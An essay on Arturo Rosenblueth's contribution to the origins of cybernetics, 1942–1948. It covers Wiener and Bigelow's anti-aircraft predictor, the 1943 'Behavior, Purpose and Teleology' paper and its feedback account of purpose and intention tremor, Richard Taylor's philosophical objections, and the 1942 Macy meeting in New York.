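# Arturo Rosenblueth's part in the origins of cybernetics, 1942–1948

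## How the work began, and three views of Rosenblueth's part

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), settled on the name in the summer of 1947 and published a book under it in 1948. The main idea, which is older than the name, is that the gap between the present state and the goal drives the next correction, as in a thermostat, the steering engine of a ship or a person reaching for a pencil. In January 1943 Wiener, the engineer Julian Bigelow and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a short paper, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which argued that purposeful behaviour is behaviour of this kind in both animals and machines.

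Wiener became far more famous for cybernetics than Rosenblueth did, but he dedicated the 1948 book to Rosenblueth, his "companion in science" of many years. Historians still disagree about how much Rosenblueth contributed. The evidence is limited to some wartime reports, a few letters (one of which Wiener never posted), and recollections that the people involved wrote down years later.

### The dinners at Harvard

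Guzik Glantz, in *Entre la experimentación y los modelos abstractos*, reconstructs Rosenblueth's life largely from archives. Rosenblueth came from the northern state of Chihuahua, broke off his medical studies for lack of money, played the piano in restaurants and silent cinemas, and finally qualified in Paris in 1927. In 1930 he went to Harvard Medical School on a Guggenheim fellowship to work under Walter B. Cannon, the most eminent physiologist of the time. He stayed until 1944 and wrote 91 papers, 13 of them with Cannon. The papers dealt mainly with how nerves pass on their signals. In them he argued that the process was chemical, when the usual view was that it was electrical.

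Cannon's 1932 book *The Wisdom of the Body* dealt with homeostasis, the body's way of holding its internal conditions steady. So Rosenblueth had worked alongside the best-known researcher on bodily self-regulation for about ten years before he and Wiener wrote about feedback.

At Harvard, Rosenblueth also ran a monthly discussion club on scientific method. Wiener recalls in *Cybernetics* (1948) that the group ate dinner at a round table in Vanderbilt Hall, and then a member or guest gave a paper. The criticism that followed was "good-natured but unsparing", and people who could not take it did not come back. Most members were young medical scientists, but the physicist Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a Mexican like Rosenblueth who taught at MIT, brought colleagues, including Wiener. According to the University of Illinois Archives, Wiener and Rosenblueth met in 1933.

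Wiener and Rosenblueth both became convinced that science should next move into the neglected ground between established fields. Wiener wrote that ten physiologists who know no mathematics will get no further with a mathematical problem than one. Pairing such a physiologist with a mathematician who knows no physiology doesn't help either, since neither can state a problem that the other can use. Wiener credits Rosenblueth with insisting on a standing team of specialists, each with a sound training in the neighbours' subjects. The mathematician must be able to criticise and suggest experiments, but need not be able to run them. The two men wanted an institute built on this plan, but did not yet have a particular subject for it.

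### Predicting an aeroplane

The war posed the problem of hitting fast aeroplanes from the ground. Earlier targets had moved slowly compared with the projectiles fired at them, but by 1940 an aeroplane flew at a sizeable fraction of the speed of a shell. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison puts the shell's flight at up to 20 seconds, so a gunner who aims at the plane will miss it. The gun has to point at the place where plane and shell will meet, and a person or a machine has to work out where that is.

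The simplest way to predict where a plane will be is to extend its present course in a straight line. This has some merit because pilots prefer to fly straight, since weaving would keep them in the dangerous area longer. But after the first burst, the pilot will probably start to dodge. If pilots could dodge in any way they liked, predicting their course would be about as hard as guessing a good poker player's next move.

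Wiener gave several reasons why a pilot cannot maneuver with complete freedom. Too sharp a turn will make the pilot black out and may break up the plane. The pilot steers only by moving the control surfaces, and the air flow around them takes a moment to settle. Even then, the movement directly changes only the plane's acceleration, and it takes time for that to change the plane's velocity and then its position. Frightened people also fall back on their training. Because of these limits, a plane's recent path gives some indication of where it will go next, so it seemed worth trying to predict a curved path.

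Most batteries also relied on a human gun-pointer, who followed the target and fed its position to the machinery. The gun-pointer's delays and errors affected the calculation, so the designer had to describe the gun-pointer mathematically, as one more component.

Wiener tested his first design on MIT's differential analyser, a mechanical computer. The better the circuit predicted a straight flight path, the more wildly it overshot when the plane turned. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, dates the resulting contract with the National Defense Research Committee, the American agency for weapons research, to 1 December 1940. Bigelow joined as engineer, and he and Wiener turned to statistics.

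In the project's final report, Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, the working formula is quite simple. Let $X_n$ be one coordinate of the aircraft's position at second $n$. The prediction for 20 seconds later is a weighted sum of the present position and the ten before it:

$$X'_{n+20} = \sum_{k=0}^{10} y_k X_{n-k}$$

Wiener chose the weights $y_k$ to minimize the average squared distance between predicted and actual position. He calculated them from the autocorrelation of the flight, which measures how closely its motion at one moment is related to its motion some seconds later. He knew that squared distance was the wrong measure for gunnery, because a shell that bursts a hundred yards away is as useless as one that bursts a mile away, but he could find no way to handle the right measure mathematically.

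Bigelow also built an apparatus to produce flight-like curves in the laboratory. Clockwork moved a spot of light along the wall, and a person tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow deliberately made this too hard by having the control change the second spot's speed instead of its position, and by adding a device that gave the person's hand false feedback. The predictor then used the person's past errors to forecast the next ones. When the sponsors came to see it in July 1942, George Stibitz, who supervised the project, felt as if the machine had read his mind. Warren Weaver, the mathematician in charge of the programme, wondered whether the miracle he had seen was useful.

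Wiener's method was of no practical use for gunnery. Using ten seconds of past data to predict 20 seconds ahead, it brought no substantial improvement over existing methods on a flight recorded at Camp Davis in North Carolina. Mindell reports that on real flights it barely beat a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. By November 1942, Bigelow had concluded that the method had no practical application to fire control at that time. Wiener objected, reasonably, that two flights were too few for a fair comparison, but the committee ended the project in January 1943, the same month the paper with Rosenblueth appeared.

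### Feedback, and a question about patients

The notion of feedback survived. Wiener defined it roughly as using the difference between a desired pattern of motion and the actual motion as a new input, which brings the motion closer to the pattern. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction works against the error. A servomechanism is a machine that uses negative feedback to reach or hold a set position or course.

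Wiener's example is a ship's steering engine. When the helmsman turns the wheel, a linkage opens a steam valve, which stays open as long as the tiller is out of line with the wheel. The steam pushes the tiller round, and as the tiller comes into line it closes the valve and so stops itself. If friction or a heavy sea holds the tiller back, the valve stays open longer, more steam enters on the side where it is needed, and the push grows, so nobody has to know in advance how heavy the load will be.

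The arrangement has a characteristic failure that engineers call hunting. If the correction is too strong or too late, the rudder swings too far, the next correction sends it too far the other way, and the swings can grow until the mechanism breaks down.

Wiener and Bigelow came to think that voluntary movement works in the same way. Someone who picks up a pencil does not decide which muscles to contract, and hardly anyone could name them. The person wills the pencil to be picked up, and the distance between hand and pencil shrinks. To make this happen, the nervous system needs continuous information about that distance, from the eyes or from proprioception, the body's sense of where its parts are. Doctors already knew that patients lose this sense in tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that damages the nerves of the spinal cord, and can then control their movements only by watching what they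 are doing.

That is a case of too little feedback. An engineer would expect too much feedback to cause hunting, so Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was any disease in which a patient who tries to pick up a pencil overshoots and goes into an uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was a well-known one, called purpose tremor (now usually called intention tremor), and that it often went with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener called this a "most significant confirmation of our hypothesis".

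As Wiener tells it, the episode had the form of a proper test. Two people used an engineering theory to predict a symptom they had not heard of, and an expert told them it existed. The only evidence for this here is Wiener's own account in his 1948 book, which does not date the conversation.

According to Guzik Glantz, however, Wiener and Bigelow consulted Rosenblueth because they had to allow for the decisions an enemy pilot might make. She says they then invited him to join the project, and the 1943 paper grew out of their joint work. That would mean he was involved much earlier and did far more than advise on tremor. But she gives no source, and there are reasons to doubt her account. In the 1942 report, Wiener introduces the project's staff as Bigelow and a mechanic, Paul Mooney. Guzik Glantz herself records that Rosenblueth was later offered a post on a government-funded project in Illinois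 with military aims, on condition that he give up his Mexican nationality. A secret fire-control contract would hardly have been easier for him to join. He may well have talked with Wiener about pilots, but it seems unlikely that he was formally a member of the project.

### Who should have the credit?

Wiener gives Rosenblueth generous credit. He presents *Cybernetics* as the outcome of more than a decade of a joint programme with Rosenblueth, and says that they had agreed on how to work long before they chose what to work on. In his account, the war was the "deciding factor" only in that choice. This view has some merit. Most mathematicians with an oscillating predictor would not have thought of neurology or known a neurophysiologist to ask, but Wiener had by then been going to the dinners for years. On this view, the tremor question was the first result of a long collaboration in which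 Rosenblueth was an equal partner.

Some of Rosenblueth's admirers read more into this account than it contains. Guzik Glantz writes that Wiener recognised the dinners as the place where people first discussed the seminal ideas of cybernetics. Wiener's own claim in his introduction is more modest. He says the dinners played an important and permanent part in the members' scientific development, and he brings in feedback only with the war work and with Bigelow. Wiener was also not a neutral witness on credit. Mindell points out that he almost never cited the engineers who had worked out the theory of feedback before him, among them Harold Black, Harry Nyquist, Bode and Harold Hazen, although he knew several of them or their work. The gunnery work was secret and Wiener had fallen out with military research, so a history in which the idea grew up between a mathematician and a physiologist suited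 him. His friendship with Rosenblueth was real, but it doesn't show that he divided the credit correctly.

Galison starts from the problem facing an anti-aircraft crew, who cannot talk to the enemy pilot or even see him. They have only the plane's track, which doesn't show whether a wobble comes from the pilot, the airframe or the wind. So Wiener treated pilot and plane together as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. He then had to describe his own side's gunner, who also has delays and habits, and the same approach worked. By that point, Galison says, "the train of generalizations is rolling". If pilot and gunner are both servomechanisms, anyone pursuing a goal might be one too. Intention then becomes a pattern of self-correction visible from outside, and positing a mental state behind it adds nothing. In his original article, Galison (1994) went so far as to argue that one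 cannot understand the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices without tracing them back to the wartime picture of the pilot as a servomechanism.

The anti-aircraft work explains why the theory viewed purpose so strictly from the outside, which the dinners do not. Physiologists routinely study the inside of an organism, but people trying to shoot down a pilot they don't know can observe only how the plane moves.

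The dates weaken Galison's account somewhat. He emphasizes the astonishment that the predictor caused, "positively uncanny" in his words, and its effect on Wiener. But the sponsors saw the machine in July 1942, and Rosenblueth had already presented the feedback view of purpose at a meeting in New York that May. Wiener and Bigelow had known the predictor longer than their visitors had, so it could have shaped their thinking earlier, but the July demonstration came too late to be the origin of that view. Galison's argument also has a logical gap. The formula above contains past positions and weights but no goal, and it would work equally well for a plane drifting with the wind. Explaining purpose, rather than just predicting a track, requires the idea of an error that somebody or something is correcting, and that idea came from steering engines and gun controls.

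In May 1941 Hazen, an engineer on the same research programme, wrote to Weaver that they ought to learn as much as possible about the "human being as a servo", by which he meant the crews on their own side, not an enemy pilot. Mindell quotes the letter to show that the idea was already current among control engineers when Wiener took it up, which Mindell dates to the spring of 1942. His account supports Galison's claim that cybernetics came out of war work, but it traces the origin to control engineers as a profession and makes the hidden enemy less essential.

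The third answer puts physiology first. The sociologist and historian Andrew Pickering introduces the 1943 paper in a collection of founding texts on complexity science. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, he traces the paper to the predictor, as Galison does, but considers its boldest step to be erasing the difference between machines, animals and humans. He takes this to reflect Rosenblueth's thinking, citing a 2022 article by Burbano and Reyes on Mexican intellectual networks in the founding of the field. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, who knew Wiener and Rosenblueth, made a similar point in a 1976 interview when they said that Wiener depended on a biologist.

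The best argument on this side is that Rosenblueth was better placed than the engineers to generalise. Engineers had long known that governors and servomechanisms corrected themselves, and Hazen could call a gunner a servo without concluding anything about animals. The claim that one analysis covers torpedoes, animals and people is partly about living things, and Rosenblueth, as a pupil of Cannon's, had both the examples and the standing to make it. He was also the one who presented it to the doctors and social scientists in New York.

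The Romanian doctor Ștefan Odobleja put forward a more extreme version, which should carry little weight. He declared in 1978 that Rosenblueth's claim to cybernetics against Wiener's was undeniable and that the initiative had belonged to the doctors (reprinted in Vlada 2022). In the same statement, he claimed to have set out cybernetics himself in a book of 1938–1939. A more cautious recent source, the online notebook entry *Arturo Rosenblueth Sterns (1900--1970)*, last updated in April 2025, calls Rosenblueth "perhaps the key collaborator" of Wiener, though its writer describes the entry as an inadequate placeholder.

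### A fact, or the frame?

Views of Rosenblueth's part differ mainly on whether he supplied a medical fact that confirmed a theory Wiener and Bigelow already had, or supplied the framework itself, the conviction that a patient and a steering engine are the same kind of thing for the purposes of science.

Wiener's story of the tremor supports the view that Rosenblueth supplied a fact. In the story, Wiener already had the hypothesis when he consulted Rosenblueth, and the earlier history of the predictor makes this order believable. In his first months on the problem, Wiener had watched a circuit overshoot at corners, and that experience could have led him, without a doctor's help, to ask about patients who overshoot. Bigelow's apparatus also supports this order. By the early summer of 1942 he was interfering with what an operator's hand could feel and recording the errors, which is close to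 a laboratory version of the tabes case. The evidence would be stronger if we knew he had designed the apparatus before the talk with Rosenblueth, but no one can say whether he did.

On the other hand, the question about the patient makes sense only to someone who already expects nerves and machines to fail in similar ways, as Wiener did when he walked in. He could have picked up that expectation from engineers like Hazen, from years of Rosenblueth's dinners, or from both, and he may not have known which.

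On 22 June 1942 Wiener wrote a letter to the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane about the link between his own work on control and behaviourism, the school that studies animals purely by what they do. In the letter, which he marked "not sent", he said that examining an instrument in this behaviourist way was fundamental in communication engineering. The letter shows that within weeks of the New York meeting Wiener had the idea and regarded it as an engineer's as much as a biologist's. It cannot show where he got it, because Rosenblueth had already presented the idea in public by then.

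That leaves the 1943 paper itself, which all three men signed. Rosenblueth's name comes first on it, where alphabetical order would have put Bigelow's.

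## The feedback account of purpose and the objections to it

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to define and classify behaviour as an outside observer sees it, and to persuade scientists that purpose is an important concept. Rosenblueth had presented the material in the paper in New York in May 1942. The paper is seven pages long and has no equations or references.

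### Studying things from outside

The three men begin by distinguishing two ways to study an object that can be considered more or less apart from its surroundings. The object's output is any change it produces in the surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes it. A behaviouristic study examines the output and how it relates to the input, and leaves out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. What they call a functional study is mainly about that internal organisation.

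By these definitions, most of Rosenblueth's earlier work was functional, since he had spent years studying how nerves transmit signals. The behavioristic method was therefore a slightly odd one for him to endorse, but it suits the argument. A cat and a torpedo have very little in common internally, so any likeness between them has to be in what they do.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. The paper describes this definition as too broad to be useful until it is subdivided, and most of the paper is about how to do so.

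### The classification

The first division is between active and passive behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy in its output, even if it stored that energy earlier. The behaviour of a thrown object is passive, and so is that of a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays outside it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise as purposeless, or random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Many machines are not purposeful by this definition. People design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it is not moving towards a final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but its owner can fire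 it at random. By contrast, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it works. According to the paper, engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback, which it calls teleological, and behaviour without it. Feedback here means only negative feedback. In an amplifier with positive feedback, some of the output returns with the same sign as the input, so it adds to the input rather than correcting it.

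"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a snake striking at a frog as an example of purpose without feedback. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the retina to the central nervous system and then to the muscles before it ended. This argument is physiological, since it depends on what happens inside the snake. A behaviouristic test would require moving the frog after the strike had begun and seeing whether the snake's head followed it.

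Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information about distance but not about time. The cat's prediction is first-order, since it must foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both target and stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order. The stone-thrower has the same problem as an anti-aircraft gunner, though "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions the predictor.

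Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in being capable of much higher orders of prediction, while a rat or a dog probably can't manage the third or fourth order. They offer no evidence for this speculation and no rule for counting orders beyond their examples. They admit that their classification of behavior is somewhat arbitrary, since each division picks out one interesting feature and lumps everything else together. They chose it because it draws attention to prediction and purpose and applies to both machines and living things.

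### Why strong correction causes hunting

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" illustrates hunting with an imaginary machine that steers towards a moving light. Each time the machine overshoots, the light acts on it more strongly from the other side, until it misses the light altogether.

They give no mathematics for this. A simple model, which is an illustration and not theirs, shows what is going on. Let $e_n$ be the error at step $n$, and suppose that each correction removes $k$ times the current error. Then

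$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

If the error starts at 10 and $k = 0.5$, each correction removes half the error, so it shrinks to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on toward zero. If $k = 2.2$, each correction is more than twice as large as it should be, and the error goes to −12, 14.4, −17.28. A minus sign means that the object is on the other side of the goal from where it started. Each correction is in the right direction but is so large that it increases the error. In this model the swings grow whenever $k$ is above 2. Between 1 and 2 the object overshoots but still settles down.

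Delay can do the same damage when the correction is not especially strong. With $k = 1.2$ and no delay, the error goes −2, 0.4, −0.08 and is soon negligible. Now suppose that each correction uses the error from one step earlier, because news of the present error hasn't arrived yet:

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - k\,e_{n-1}$$

If the error has stood at 10 for two steps and $k$ is still 1.2, the next errors are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.12, and the swings keep growing. The object has already crossed the goal when the old correction arrives and pushes it further out. A correction that arrives half a cycle late has the wrong sign. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" makes the same point when it says that badly damped feedback becomes positive instead of negative at certain frequencies of oscillation.

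### The patient with the glass of water

Rosenblueth and colleagues then turn to a patient with a damaged cerebellum. The patient has no obvious motor problem at rest. But if he picks up a glass of water and tries to drink from it, his arm begins to shake, and the shaking grows as the glass gets nearer to his lips, so that the water spills. This is the purpose tremor that Rosenblueth had named in answer to Wiener and Bigelow's question. Rosenblueth and his colleagues found the likeness to an undamped machine so vivid that they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms the nervous system uses in purposeful movement.

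The 1943 paper's only evidence is the resemblance between intention tremor and the oscillation of a machine with undamped feedback. A neurologist had already linked the tremor to correction two decades earlier. *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* (Kakei, Manto and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot described intention tremor in a lecture in 1868, and that the British neurologist Gordon Holmes gave a detailed account of cerebellar tremors in 1922. Holmes described a finger that shoots past its mark, comes back too far, and sways about the target until it touches it. He thought the tremor arose partly because the patient has to correct errors of range and direction. The 1943 paper added a general theory, already worked out on machines, of why corrections can make an error grow.

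Recent research partly supports the proposal about the cerebellum. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* (2020), Zimmet, Cao and colleagues compared 11 patients with 11 healthy people of similar ages. Each participant sat with one arm hidden from view in a robotic frame that allowed only the elbow to bend. A dot showed the position of the fingertip, and the participant tried to keep the dot on a moving target. The target's motion combined 15 sine waves, which made it very hard to anticipate. The patients corrected their errors about as strongly as the healthy people did, but they lagged further behind the target.

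In the model that best explained this difference, healthy people had what engineers call a Smith predictor, which estimates the result of a movement before the delayed feedback arrives, and patients had none. When the researchers altered what patients saw of their own movement to offset the delay, the patients over- and undershot less. In terms of the illustration above, the patients' $k$ was normal and the delay caused their trouble.

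The current view of the cerebellum is close to what Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed, but they thought it controlled feedback, whereas it now seems to predict the body's own movements so that slow feedback does no harm. Prediction has a prominent place in their classification of behavior, but there it means foreseeing the path of a mouse or a stone. They did not consider that the nervous system might also have to predict where the body's own arm is.

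According to the 2025 review *Cerebellar syndromes*, there is now a consensus that cerebellar damage impairs an internal forward model, which predicts a movement's result from the present state and the outgoing commands. The review extends this failure of prediction to balance, thought and emotion, so the 1943 proposal was probably too narrow in mentioning only movement. Some details are still unsettled. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, a follow-up to the robot-arm study, reported that the disease delays both kinds of control by different amounts.

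The tremor is also less like a hunting machine than the paper suggests, so the analogy was a good guide to where to look but did not yet explain the disease. A simple feedback loop swings regularly, but Kakei and colleagues note that intention tremor is sometimes irregular. They also report that damage to the cerebellar cortex alone usually doesn't cause it, and that the damage responsible is usually in the pathway from the cerebellum towards the thalamus.

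### Teleology without future causes

Scientists generally distrusted teleology in 1943, because explaining an event by its goal seemed to mean that something in the future caused something in the present. Rosenblueth and his colleagues agreed that this was unacceptable, but thought that scientists had also rejected the concept of purpose, and that they needed this concept to understand some kinds of behaviour.

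Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow narrowed "teleology" to mean behaviour controlled by negative feedback. When a torpedo turns towards a ship, signals it is receiving at that moment move its rudder. The explosion has not happened yet, so it does not cause the turn. Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism, and its opposite is behaviour that lacks this kind of control.

The three men declined to discuss causality in their 1943 paper, beyond describing it as a one-way relationship and holding that purposefulness was independent of it. Later writers have often restated their argument in terms of circular causes. *The Engineering of Purpose*, for example, presents it as an argument about present causes with present effects, acting in a loop. This is a natural way to develop the argument, but it isn't in the original paper. The 1943 argument shows that a system can head for a goal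 without the future acting on it. It doesn't settle whether all purpose is of this kind.

### Likeness and difference between machines and organisms

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claims that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and living things, although narrower classes may belong to only one of them. No machine of the time could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolled on wheels. The paper argues that scientists should study both in the same way unless one group turns out to have a quality that the other lacks altogether, and says that no such quality has appeared "so far".

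Pickering is right that the paper erases differences between organisms and machines in behaviour, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also gives about a page to their differences in structure. Organisms consist largely of colloids and big protein molecules, and machines mostly of metal. Machines get their flexibility from speed, and organisms from having many parts working at once. A television receiver scans about 20 million points a second, one after another, as if it had a retina with a single cone. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, but the fastest nerve fibres carry only about a thousand impulses a second. Future engineers might build robots out of proteins, but "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat".

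Rosenblueth probably supplied the physiology. If so, he contributed as much to this account of the differences between animals and machines as to the claim that they are alike. He doesn't seem to have thought that animals were simply machines.

### Two problems inside the paper

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but a few lines later it describes a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. The two claims may be reconciled by the paper's explanation that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". In the paper's example of a snake striking at a frog, the snake sees the frog before it strikes, so it has received a signal from the goal even if it receives no more once it is moving.

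This works for the snake, although a single look beforehand hardly corrects an error. It doesn't work for the paper's other example, a machine that can't detect light but that someone has set to run into a shining object. Only the person who aimed the machine received a signal from its goal. The same is true of a gun, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had just ruled out as not intrinsically purposeful. The paper would have done better to call only behaviour with feedback intrinsically purposeful, and to treat the snake's look, aim and strike as one piece of behaviour.

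The other, more serious problem is that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" seems inconsistent about whether purpose depends on the observer. It defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that may be interpreted as directed to a goal, but also insists that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reason that people choose the purpose and not the muscle contractions, which Wiener later illustrated with the example of picking up a pencil. They think physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor areas of the brain because the current sets off the outgoing pathways without setting off a purpose.

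This argument for the reality of purpose sounds like Rosenblueth's, though nobody recorded who wrote which passage. It rests on people's awareness of their own voluntary activity, which the paper's method excludes because it is neither an input nor an output. Rosenblueth and his co-authors concede that their definition of purpose is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because it is useful.

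### Richard Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, was the paper's most persistent early critic. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* published his criticisms, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor says he took up the seven-year-old essay because cybernetics, and Wiener's book in particular, had given it an importance that was not obvious when it appeared.

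Some of his objections are about definitions. If behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He is right, but this does little harm to the account. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had already called the definition too broad by itself, and its first division excludes a still object, which isn't the source of any output energy.

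Taylor's more important objection is to the word "correlation". "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation with something else, but it never defines correlation. Taylor assumes the word has its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. But everything ends up in some relationship to something. For example, a wall clock that stops at eleven has reached a final position, but nobody thinks that position was its goal.

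Rózsahegyi (1969) uses the example of the clock in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian essay on the idea of inner purpose in cybernetics. On her reading, Rosenblueth and Wiener would answer that eleven o'clock plays no part in the clock's internal organisation, whereas the target does in the torpedo's. The answer is good, but it appeals to internal organisation, which a behaviouristic study is supposed to ignore.

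Taylor also doubted that anyone could say what an inanimate object's goal was without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, without Bigelow as co-author, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They began by complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper. Their best-known example is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if it were controlled by suitable mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver.

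The difference hardly matters to the man on the road, who should get out of the way in either case. But the example assumes what Taylor disputed, because it starts by stating the car's purpose. Someone who saw only the car might think that the driver wanted to frighten the man, or to catch up with him and return his wallet. Behaviour can rule out some of these purposes, especially over a long observation, but it may never narrow them down to one.

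The two men had a stronger case when they argued that a servomechanism's goal does not depend on human purposes. According to Rózsahegyi, they pointed out that the goal of a light-sensitive machine might be to find light or to avoid it, depending on the machine. A torpedo that circles back and homes in on the ship that fired it would also support their view. Nobody wanted that to happen, but the torpedo is still correcting its course towards a target, and one needs to know this to predict what it will do.

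The goal is less clear in such cases. Rózsahegyi describes a difficulty that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1963. By the 1943 definition the goal is a final state, but by the same paper's account of feedback the goal sends out signals that guide the behaviour. A final state can't send signals before it exists. The signals come from an object, such as the light or the ship, which is there all along. Some of Rosenblueth and Wiener's own examples treat the goal as an object rather than a final state, as when they call the rabbit the goal of a mechanical dog that chases it.

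The goal can't simply be the object either, because the same light guides both the machine that seeks it and the machine that avoids it. People also often look for things that aren't there. Someone who searches an empty drawer for a key is acting on purpose, though there is no key in it to send signals. Explaining this requires supposing that the person carries a record of what they are looking for and compares what they find with it. That comparison is still feedback, and engineers build machines that work this way, but the record is inside the system, so the feedback account can meet this objection only by no longer describing purpose strictly from the outside.

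Rózsahegyi concludes that one cannot explain the goals of an automatic machine without referring to the people who built it. This may be true of torpedoes, but the argument doesn't extend to animals such as cats, which nobody built. Falk later defends the feedback account against Taylor in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, arguing that evolution explains how naturally adapted feedback systems come to exist, although evolution itself has no purpose and isn't a feedback system. This fills a gap in the 1943 paper, which doesn't discuss where an animal's goals come from.

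In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had made the position much clearer, and that Rosenblueth and Wiener were right to criticize him for not saying what he thought purpose was. He now explained purpose in terms of belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. On this view, a torpedo has no purpose, however well it steers.

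By this point the dispute was partly about the word "teleological." Rosenblueth and Wiener could define it as they liked, and Taylor's objections don't affect their claim that animals and machines both steer by correcting errors. But they had also called purpose a physiological fact, which is a claim about what purpose in people is. Taylor had good reason to deny that they had shown human purpose to be nothing more than error correction.

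Taylor also wrote in the rejoinder that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had proposed nearly the same thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. If Taylor was right, the idea that self-correcting machines have purposes was 26 years old when Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published it. Their more original contribution was to link a patient's inability to drink a glass of water to the engineers' account of how such machines fail.

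## The meetings in New York and Princeton, 1942–1946

Rosenblueth presented the argument of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" at a meeting in New York from 13 to 15 May 1942, eight months before the paper appeared in print. The small group, mostly psychiatrists and psychologists, had met to discuss "cerebral inhibition", the brain's suppression of its own activity. Wiener and Bigelow were not invited, so Rosenblueth spoke for all three.

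### The Cerebral Inhibition meeting

The sponsor was the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a New York charity that funded medical research. *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, a history on the American Society for Cybernetics' website, traces the foundation's interest to Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran its medical office, and Lawrence K. Frank, a social scientist who had been one of its senior executives. Both had followed Cannon's work on homeostasis for about ten years. Fremont-Smith had been on the staff of Harvard Medical School until 1936, so he very likely already knew Rosenblueth, Cannon's chief collaborator, and Rosenblueth probably did not owe his invitation to Wiener.

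The programme had two topics, hypnotism and the conditioned reflex, in which an animal learns to react to a signal. It did not include feedback. The psychiatrist Milton Erickson introduced the first topic, and Howard Liddell, a Cornell psychologist who had modelled his laboratory on Ivan Pavlov's, introduced the second. The guests included Mead, Bateson, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist at the University of Illinois. Kubie had already written about circular processes in the nervous system, in a 1930 theoretical paper on nerve impulses that travel round closed loops.

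People later remembered Rosenblueth's contribution better than the announced topics, but their accounts of it differ. Wiener, who was not there, wrote in 1948 that Rosenblueth "disseminated" the ideas of the joint paper at the meeting, which suggests that he was passing on finished ideas. In the same sentence Wiener lists the paper's authors alphabetically, with Bigelow first.

Bateson and Mead both attended the three-day meeting in 1942. In their 1976 interview, which the blog post *first and second order cybernetics* (2018) reprints, Bateson said that most of the talk about feedback took place over lunch, and Mead disagreed. Their accounts may be compatible, since a guest with an unscheduled subject could well have spoken in a session and then answered questions over lunch, but both were recalling the meeting after 34 years.

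The American Society for Cybernetics gives the most dramatic account, in which Rosenblueth's presentation drew everyone's attention and Bateson and McCulloch immediately saw how the ideas applied to their own fields. The society cites no document from 1942 for this. It is also careless about details, saying that Rosenblueth and McCulloch then returned to their research at MIT, when Rosenblueth worked at Harvard and McCulloch in Chicago.

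McCulloch is a better witness because he attended the meeting and, although he was Rosenblueth's friend, did not give him the main credit for cybernetics. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, written in the late 1960s, he credits Bigelow with "the crucial and the central notion" that a pilot, or any machine or organism steering towards something, needs only information about the outcome of its last act, and that it doesn't matter what carries the information. He says only that the May 1942 meeting heard the substance of the three men's paper.

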